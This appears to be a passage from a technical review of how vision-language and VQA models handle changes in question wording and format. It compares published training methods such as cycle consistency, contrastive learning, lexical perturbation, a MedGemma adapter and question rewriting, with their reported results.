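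The inconsistency rate makes models look somewhat less reliable than they are with any one format, because a model has two chances to fail on each question. If a model got 8% of the yes/no questions and 8% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, independently of each other, its inconsistency rate would be 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%. Some open-ended answers may also have been lucky guesses, which a model would often fail to repeat in any format.

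Faulty questions could also explain part of the rate. In samples of 100, human annotators judged the answer correct for 96.5% of the open-ended questions converted to yes/no and 94.8% of those converted to multiple-choice. If no question was faulty in both versions, 8.7% of the questions (3.5% + 5.2%) would have one faulty version. Even if models got all of these wrong, more than 6 of the 15 points would remain.

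Fan and colleagues attribute the errors to attention. Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed 19% of its attention to the relevant part of the image when questions based on GQA were open-ended, compared with about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. Rewriting the question itself affected attention about three times as much as changing only an instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No".

To test whether attention affects the answers, the researchers increased the model's attention to the relevant part of the image during yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by about 1.3 points in both formats. Attention therefore has a causal effect, but the gain is small for what they call the main cause of the problem.

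Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared response formats with paraphrases more directly. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B the same question about two different images and copied parts of its internal activity from one run into the other. If copying the activity for the question's words changes the answer, the model must be using visual information already present in that activity.

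When the model had to name an object without a list of options, copying this activity had no effect. The model took the information directly from the activity that represents the image. When the prompt listed the possible answers, much of the information passed through the words of the prompt first. Paraphrasing the prompt without changing the task or response format did not change this route. For this model, response format therefore affected internal processing more than wording did.

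Giving a model a list of possible answers can improve its accuracy. On photographs, the model named 97.9% of objects correctly without a list and 100% with one. A list helped much more when the model had to say where in the picture an object was, raising accuracy from 55.7% to 72.1%. Fan and colleagues could not have detected such improvements, because they excluded every question that a model got wrong in its open-ended form. Their results show that a model can answer an open-ended question correctly and then get it wrong in a restricted format, but they do not show that restricted formats lower accuracy overall.

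### Fine-tuning on a single dataset

A broadly trained model can still become specialised through fine-tuning. In *StaR-KVQA*, Wen, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three general-purpose VLMs on either OK-VQA or FVQA, then tested each model on both datasets. Questions in both require knowledge beyond what the image shows.

| Model | Tested on | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the same dataset | Fine-tuned on the other dataset |
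|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OK-VQA | 75.7% | 76.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FVQA | 71.6% | 73.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | OK-VQA | 67.8% | 75.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | FVQA | 66.1% | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | OK-VQA | 71.4% | 74.5% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | FVQA | 70.6% | 73.7% | 66.8% |

Fine-tuning on the other dataset always lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, by 2.6 to 8.2 points. In FRAMES-VQA, by contrast, fine-tuning PaliGemma on GQA raised its accuracy on VQAv2, possibly because PaliGemma started from a lower score and still had much to learn about the task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had little room to improve, since even fine-tuning on OK-VQA itself raised its OK-VQA accuracy by only 0.6 points.

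Part of the loss relative to the original models may come from scoring. In the published examples, Gemma-3-12B's answers before fine-tuning are at least a paragraph long. If the scoring accepts a reference answer anywhere in the text, long answers have an advantage over the short ones that models usually learn to give in fine-tuning. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions of each model is therefore safer. On the same test, the version fine-tuned on the other dataset scored 6.9 to 11.2 points lower.

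Wording could be one reason for this gap. A typical FVQA question is "Which object in this image is used for play?", while an example from OK-VQA is "Name the sea shown in this picture where the ship is seen?" But these questions also require different knowledge and different kinds of answers. Wen and colleagues describe the losses as forgetting and poor generalisation, and do not isolate the effect of wording. Each result also comes from a single training run.

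Another of their experiments suggests that training on one dataset's questions is not enough to lower accuracy on another's. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same questions, but with written reasoning before each answer. After training on OK-VQA it scored 82.1% on FVQA, and after training on FVQA it scored 85.5% on OK-VQA, both well above the original model's scores. These scores may be too high, because the fine-tuned model can list several answers at once. In one published example, it gave "atlantic, pacific" as possible answers to the question about the sea.

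Fine-tuning also allows a test when the original training data is unknown. Researchers could run the two-by-two test on two copies of the same general-purpose VLM, fine-tuning one on each wording. Both copies would share the same earlier training, so any difference between them on the two wordings would come from the fine-tuning or from chance. A third copy without fine-tuning would show whether training on one wording makes the model worse at the other or only better at its own. The experiment would measure how easily a general-purpose model comes to depend on a wording, but not how much it depended on wording before fine-tuning.

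## Training models to depend less on question format

Developers can change a model's fine-tuning data, architecture or training objective, or rewrite questions before the model receives them. Most published methods are designed to make answers consistent across paraphrases. Few address the harder case, in which a model that has learned to answer "dog" to "What kind of animal is on the leash?" should give the same answer to "What is on the leash?"

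### Choosing the data and the model

The simplest change is to fine-tune on a different dataset. In the 2022 study, models fine-tuned on VQAv2 lost the least accuracy on other datasets, and Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that VQAv2 is the most diverse of the datasets they used. But even a diverse dataset can have little variety among questions that share an answer. The "chair" example comes from a model fine-tuned on VQAv2, where most questions with the answer "chair" take the form "What is ... sitting on?"

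Combining datasets might help more. A model fine-tuned on both GQA and VG would learn "dog" from questions with and without the word "animal". The researchers fine-tuned on one dataset at a time, so they did not test this.

The generative version of ALBEF often lost less accuracy than the discriminative version when tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. On VQA-CP, where the usual answers change between training and test, the generative version lost 22.5 points and the discriminative version lost 25.1 after both were pretrained on 14 million images. Without pretraining on captioned images, the generative version lost slightly more (24.8 points against 23.9). For ViLBERT, the discriminative version usually scored higher under string matching, but human raters gave the generative version higher scores on all four datasets.

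The lack of a fixed answer list matters little for "dog", which is on the lists for both GQA and VG. The researchers also report that their observations about question format hold for models other than discriminative ViLBERT.

### Pretrained language encoders

A VQA model's language encoder turns the question into numbers. In BUTD, the encoder is a small recurrent network that learns from VQAv2's training questions. In *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?*, Jolly and Kapoor (2020) replaced it with SBERT, a network pretrained to represent sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers. They also used versions of LXMERT with different parts pretrained. They then trained all the models on VQAv2 and tested them on VQA-Rephrasings.

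| Model | Pretrained parts | Original wording | Rewordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | No language encoder | 63.1% | 54.3% | 8.9 points |
| BUTD with SBERT | Language encoder | 62.5% | 57.2% | 5.3 points |
| LXMERT | None | 63.9% | 54.8% | 9.1 points |
| LXMERT | Language encoder | 64.9% | 58.2% | 6.7 points |
| LXMERT | Everything except the answer layer | 73.6% | 66.3% | 7.3 points |

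SBERT raised BUTD's accuracy on rewordings by 2.9 points and lowered it on the original questions by 0.6 points. The average cosine similarity between the representations of a question and its rewordings was 0.91 with SBERT and 0.60 with the recurrent network. A similarity of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

Pretraining almost all of LXMERT gave the highest accuracy but left a gap of 7.3 points, about 10% of its score on the original wording. Some of the improvement may come from more VQA data, since LXMERT's pretraining included VQA questions. The gap was 5.2 points for yes/no questions but 9.5 points for the group that includes object names such as "dog".

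Starting from existing pretrained weights shortens training. On a V100 GPU, LXMERT took 30 hours to train with no pretrained parts, 18 hours with a pretrained language encoder and 8 hours with nearly everything pretrained.

A better encoder may still not help when the category word is missing. Jolly and Kapoor extracted the keywords from each question and compared the representation of those keywords with that of the full question. The similarity was 0.85 for SBERT and 0.64 for the recurrent network, and they concluded that SBERT handles rewordings well because it concentrates on keywords. "Animal" is probably a keyword in "What kind of animal is on the leash?", so an encoder that gives it a lot of weight could represent "What is on the leash?" quite differently.

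### Cycle-consistent training

Another approach is to train on reworded questions. Shah and colleagues had a second model write them during training, so they needed no new annotations. Their method, *cycle consistency*, has three steps:

1. The VQA model receives an image and a question Q and predicts probabilities A′ for the possible answers.
2. A question generator receives the image and A′ and writes a new question, Q′.
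3. The VQA model answers Q′, giving a second set of probabilities, A″.

For example, the model might answer "dog" to "What animal is this?", the generator might turn that answer into "What kind of animal is in the picture?", and the model should then answer "dog" again. Training minimises

L = L_answer(A, A′) + λ_G × L_question(Q, Q′) + λ_C × L_cycle(A, A″),

where A is the correct answer. The first term penalises wrong answers to the original question, the second penalises generated questions that differ from the original, and the third penalises wrong answers to the generated question. Shah and colleagues set λ_G to 1 and λ_C to 0.5.

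The generator sometimes produces a question that doesn't fit the answer. A filter therefore keeps a generated question only if the VQA model answers it correctly or if its representation has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of the original. BUTD's accuracy on VQAv2's validation questions rose from 65.1% to 65.5% with the filter and fell to 60.8% without it. Shah and colleagues also left out the cycle loss for the first 5,500 training steps, because two untrained models could satisfy it by producing useless questions and answers that are consistent with each other.

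The next table shows results on VQA-Rephrasings before and after adding cycle consistency. CS(4) is the consensus score for all four wordings.

| Model | Accuracy on rewordings | Gap to original wording | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 51.2% → 52.6% | 10.3 → 9.9 points | 34.5% → 42.6% |
| Pythia | 54.2% → 55.7% | 9.9 → 8.9 points | 39.5% → 44.3% |
| BAN | 55.9% → 56.6% | 9.1 → 9.3 points | 39.9% → 48.2% |

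Consensus scores rose by 5 to 8 points, but accuracy on rewordings rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, and the gap between accuracy on rewordings and on the original questions hardly changed. The accuracies are more reliable evidence because the original consensus scores for Pythia and BAN do not fit the definition. The paper's text also lists Pythia's consensus gain as 8.08 points, but the results table shows that figure for BUTD. BUTD with SBERT, which does not use a question generator, was more accurate on rewordings (57.2%) than any of these models.

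Cycle consistency is poorly suited to the dog example. The generator learns to reproduce the training questions, so with GQA it would mostly learn to produce "What animal ...?" for the answer "dog". If it produced "What is on the leash?" and the VQA model failed to answer "dog", the filter would discard the question unless its representation was very close to that of the original question. The filter could therefore remove the questions that would be most useful for training the model.

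### Contrastive training

Simply adding paraphrases to the training data treats each one as a separate example. In *Contrast and Classify*, Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2021) also trained the model to represent related questions similarly. Their method, ConClaT, starts by translating each VQAv2 question into another language and back, which gave an average of 27 different versions per question. They kept those with a similarity to the original of at least 0.95 and chose three at random, for a total of about 1.6 million training examples.

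ConClaT alternates between the usual answer loss and a *contrastive loss*. Let zᵢ be the model's representation of one image–question pair and zₚ that of a related pair. The contrastive loss for the two is

−log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)],

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other pairs in the batch. The loss is small if zᵢ is much closer to zₚ than to the rest. Related pairs are paraphrases about the same image and, with less weight, any other pairs with the same answer. The batches also include difficult contrasts, such as similar questions with different answers.

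Kant and colleagues used a transformer model with a pretrained language encoder. Training on paraphrases raised its CS(4) on VQA-Rephrasings by 0.54 points, from 51.82% to 52.36%, and adding ConClaT's contrastive loss raised it another 1.63 points, to 53.99%. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 66.46% to 66.31% with paraphrases, then rose to 66.98% with the contrastive loss. Even without paraphrases, the model scored 3.6 points higher on CS(4) than BAN with cycle consistency, so the choice of model mattered more than either training method.

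The quality of the paraphrases also mattered. When questions from Shah and colleagues' generator replaced the translated ones, accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 64.5%, and ConClaT raised it only to 64.7%. The main drawback is that the model must train on nearly four times as many examples, with batches twice as large when both losses are used. Kant and colleagues trained on four GPUs.

ConClaT has one advantage for the dog example, because it draws together questions that share an answer, even if they are not paraphrases. "What kind of animal is this?" and "Who is holding the Frisbee?" would count as related if both had the answer "dog". But both formats have to be in the training data. The paraphrases will not supply a missing format, because the similarity threshold of 0.95 favours paraphrases that keep the word "animal".

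### Replacing words and phrases

Translation can change a question's meaning, so in *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2020) made smaller changes using rules from two large language databases. They replaced words with synonyms ("refrigerator" with "fridge") and phrases with equivalent ones ("participating in" with "taking part in"). In some yes/no questions, they replaced adjectives or verbs with their opposites ("open" with "closed"), which reverses the correct answer.

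Their method requires a *neural module network*, which answers a question in several steps and chooses at each step how much to use modules for tasks such as finding an object or describing it. Two versions of a question should need the same steps. The researchers therefore added a loss

λ × Σₜ d(wₜ, w̃ₜ),

where wₜ and w̃ₜ are the module weights at step t for the original and the changed question, and d is the distance between them. They applied this loss in about a fifth of training steps.

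On questions changed by their rules, accuracy for the XNM network rose from 64.7% to 68.1%, and its consensus score for pairs of questions rose from 68.8% to 74.4%. The consensus gain was 8.7 points for opposites and 5.3 for synonyms, but only 1.1 for longer phrases. The same rules produced the changes in training and in the test, so the model had been trained on these kinds of substitution. On the human rewordings in VQA-Rephrasings, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points and consensus by 0.4.

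The rules are easy to apply and need no new annotations, but the method only works with models that have modules. Word replacement could help with failures like "What snack is this?", where the fine-tuning data used "food" instead. It would not turn "What animal is on the leash?" into "What is on the leash?", because each rule replaces a word or phrase rather than removing information. The loss on module weights could still be useful if developers supplied such pairs themselves, since both questions require finding the leash and naming what is on it.

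*IQ-VQA* (2020) goes beyond paraphrases by training models on questions whose answers follow from the original question and answer. This training also made models more robust on VQA-Rephrasings, although the test counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original wording.

### Consistency and accuracy in MedGemma

These methods train a whole VQA model, which takes a lot of computation for a large VLM. Sadanandan and Behzadan instead trained a small *adapter*, a set of weights added to MedGemma-4B that leaves the original ones unchanged. The adapter had 4.38 million weights, about 0.1% of the model's total, in layers 15 to 19 of the language model. They chose these layers because feature 3818, which affects the model's yes/no answers, is in layer 17. They did not change the part of the model that processes images.

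For each X-ray, the model received a yes/no question and a paraphrase. Let p and p′ be the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" for each wording, and y the correct answer. The loss was

L = ½ [KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)] + λ [−log p(y) − log p′(y)],

with λ = 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖p′) = Σ p log(p/p′), is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The first part of the loss therefore rewards consistency, and the second rewards accuracy.

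Sadanandan and Behzadan first tried the consistency loss alone, and within one epoch (a full pass through the training data) the model was answering "Yes" to everything. An example with invented probabilities shows why:

| P(yes), original | P(yes), paraphrase | Consistency loss | Accuracy loss if "yes" is correct | Accuracy loss if "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 2.81 |
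| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 | 9.21 |

A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 has the lowest possible consistency loss on every pair. The consistency loss doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a model that always answers "no" would score just as well. The accuracy loss penalizes both. If half the correct answers are "no", the model in the second row has an average accuracy loss of about 4.6.

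With both losses, the adapter produced these results:

| Test | Model | Flip rate | Accuracy | Average change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 questions, American X-rays | Original | 14.6% | 84.2% | 1.63 |
| 158 questions, American X-rays | With adapter | 4.4% | 82.3% | 0.33 |
| 250 questions, Spanish X-rays | Original | 13.6% | 66.4% | 1.08 |
| 250 questions, Spanish X-rays | With adapter | 7.8% | 69.4% | 0.35 |

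On the American X-rays, flips fell from 23 to 7. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130, which could easily be chance. The margin between "yes" and "no" also changed much less between wordings. The right answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so the model could not have scored 82.3% by always giving the same answer. The adapter was trained only on American X-rays, and it had less effect on flips on the Spanish ones. The Spanish results need checking, because neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 questions is a whole number.

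An adapter in layers 0 to 10 worked better than one near feature 3818. On a validation set, it reduced the average change in margin by 86%, compared with 80% for an adapter in layers 15 to 19 and 63% for one in layers 25 to 33. All three adapters eliminated the flips on that set. The best layers to adapt are therefore not necessarily those where researchers find a cause of the problem.

Training took only 500 pairs of questions and three epochs, but every pair needed a correct answer. The researchers tested one model on yes/no questions, so it is unclear whether the method would help with an answer like "dog". For such questions, the consistency loss could also push the model to give the same probabilities for both versions when they should differ. "What is on the leash?" leaves more possible answers than "What animal is on the leash?", so if the picture is unclear, a good model might reasonably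 give "toy" some probability for the first question but not for the second. Training on the correct answer to both versions would not force the probabilities to match.

### Consistency between different questions

Consistency training does not always collapse without an accuracy term. In *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on pairs of questions whose answers imply each other. For example, if the answer to "Has the batter hit the ball?" is "yes", the ball should be moving away from the batter. GPT-4.1 wrote the pairs for 5,000 photographs. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and is trained to produce answers like those with the highest reward. An answer earned up to 1 for being correct and 0.5 for agreeing with the answer to the other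 question.

The 3-billion-parameter model answered both questions correctly in 33.2% of test pairs before training and 64.4% afterwards. With the consistency reward alone, it still reached 61.7%. A likely reason is that answering "yes" to both questions earns no reward when the second asks whether the ball is moving towards or away from the batter. In the MedGemma experiment, both wordings had the same correct answer, so a model could be consistent by always giving the same answer.

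Most of the gain came from the training questions. When Jing and colleagues replaced them with questions from another training set, the model got both answers right in only 41.7% of pairs. The researchers had made the test pairs in a similar way to the training questions, which may have helped the model, but its accuracy also rose from 64.4% to 80.2% on V\*Bench, a separate test of visual search.

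The method could use pairs such as "What kind of animal is on the leash?" and "What is on the leash?" The correct answer to both is "dog", so a model that gave every question the same answer would again earn the consistency reward. The accuracy reward would therefore be essential.

### Rewriting the question before the model receives it

If retraining is too expensive or the model's weights are unavailable, developers can change the input instead, for example by rewriting every question in a standard form. "Can pneumothorax be identified?" and "Does this show pneumothorax?" could both become "Is there a pneumothorax?"

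If a rewriting step turned every paraphrase into the same question, a model that always chooses its most probable answer would never change its answer between paraphrases. But it could still be consistently wrong. The rewriting step also must not turn a question about ruling out a finding into one about its presence.

A standard form is harder to find for open-ended questions. For a model fine-tuned on GQA, the best form might be "What kind of animal is holding the Frisbee?", but someone who sees only the question "Who is holding the Frisbee?" cannot know whether the answer is an animal or a child. Adding the wrong category word could cause a new error.

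Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2023), in *Rephrase, Augment, Reason*, avoid this problem by using the image. In their method, RepARe, a VLM describes the image and the relevant objects in it. Its language model adds some of this information to the question to produce four new versions. The VLM answers these and the original, and RepARe keeps the answer with the highest probability. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 points on VQAv2 and 7.9 points on VizWiz. Always choosing the best version would have raised it by up to 9.8 and 20.1 points, so the most probable answer is not always the best one.

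RepARe could restore the missing word "animal", but it needs several extra model calls for every question. The first description may also name the dog, in which case the VLM has solved the problem before rewriting the question. A model like ViLBERT, fine-tuned only to choose answers from a list, would need a separate model to write the description.

### Which methods face unfamiliar formats

The tests behind these results differ in how unfamiliar the wording was.

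| Method | Tested on | Formats absent from training? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of dataset and model type | Other VQA datasets | Some were rare or absent, but images and answers also changed |
| Pretrained encoders, cycle consistency, ConClaT | Human paraphrases | Not checked |
| Word and phrase replacement | Replacements from the same rules, human paraphrases | No for the replacements, not checked for the paraphrases |
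| MedGemma adapter | Paraphrases about American and Spanish X-rays | Not checked |
| Consistency between different questions | Similar question pairs, other benchmarks | Not controlled |
| RepARe | Ordinary benchmark questions | No training involved |

None of these studies tested whether its method helped with a question format withheld from training. Hudson and Manning's structure split of GQA does withhold formats, but their Neural State Machine was no less sensitive to the change than the older MAC model. None of the fine-tuning methods in FRAMES-VQA eliminated the performance gap on paraphrased questions.

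A more direct remedy would be to write the missing questions. GQA's scene graphs record which object is on a leash or holding a Frisbee, so a program could produce both "What is on the leash?" and "What kind of animal is on the leash?" for the same photograph. People would need to check a sample for questions with several good answers. Developers could add these pairs to the training data and hold out "Who is ...?" questions about dogs for the test. If the model improved only on "What is ...?" questions, it would have learned just one more format. If it also did better on "Who is ...?" questions than a model trained on the same number of additional "What kind of animal ...?" questions, the training would have made the answer "dog" less dependent on question format in general.
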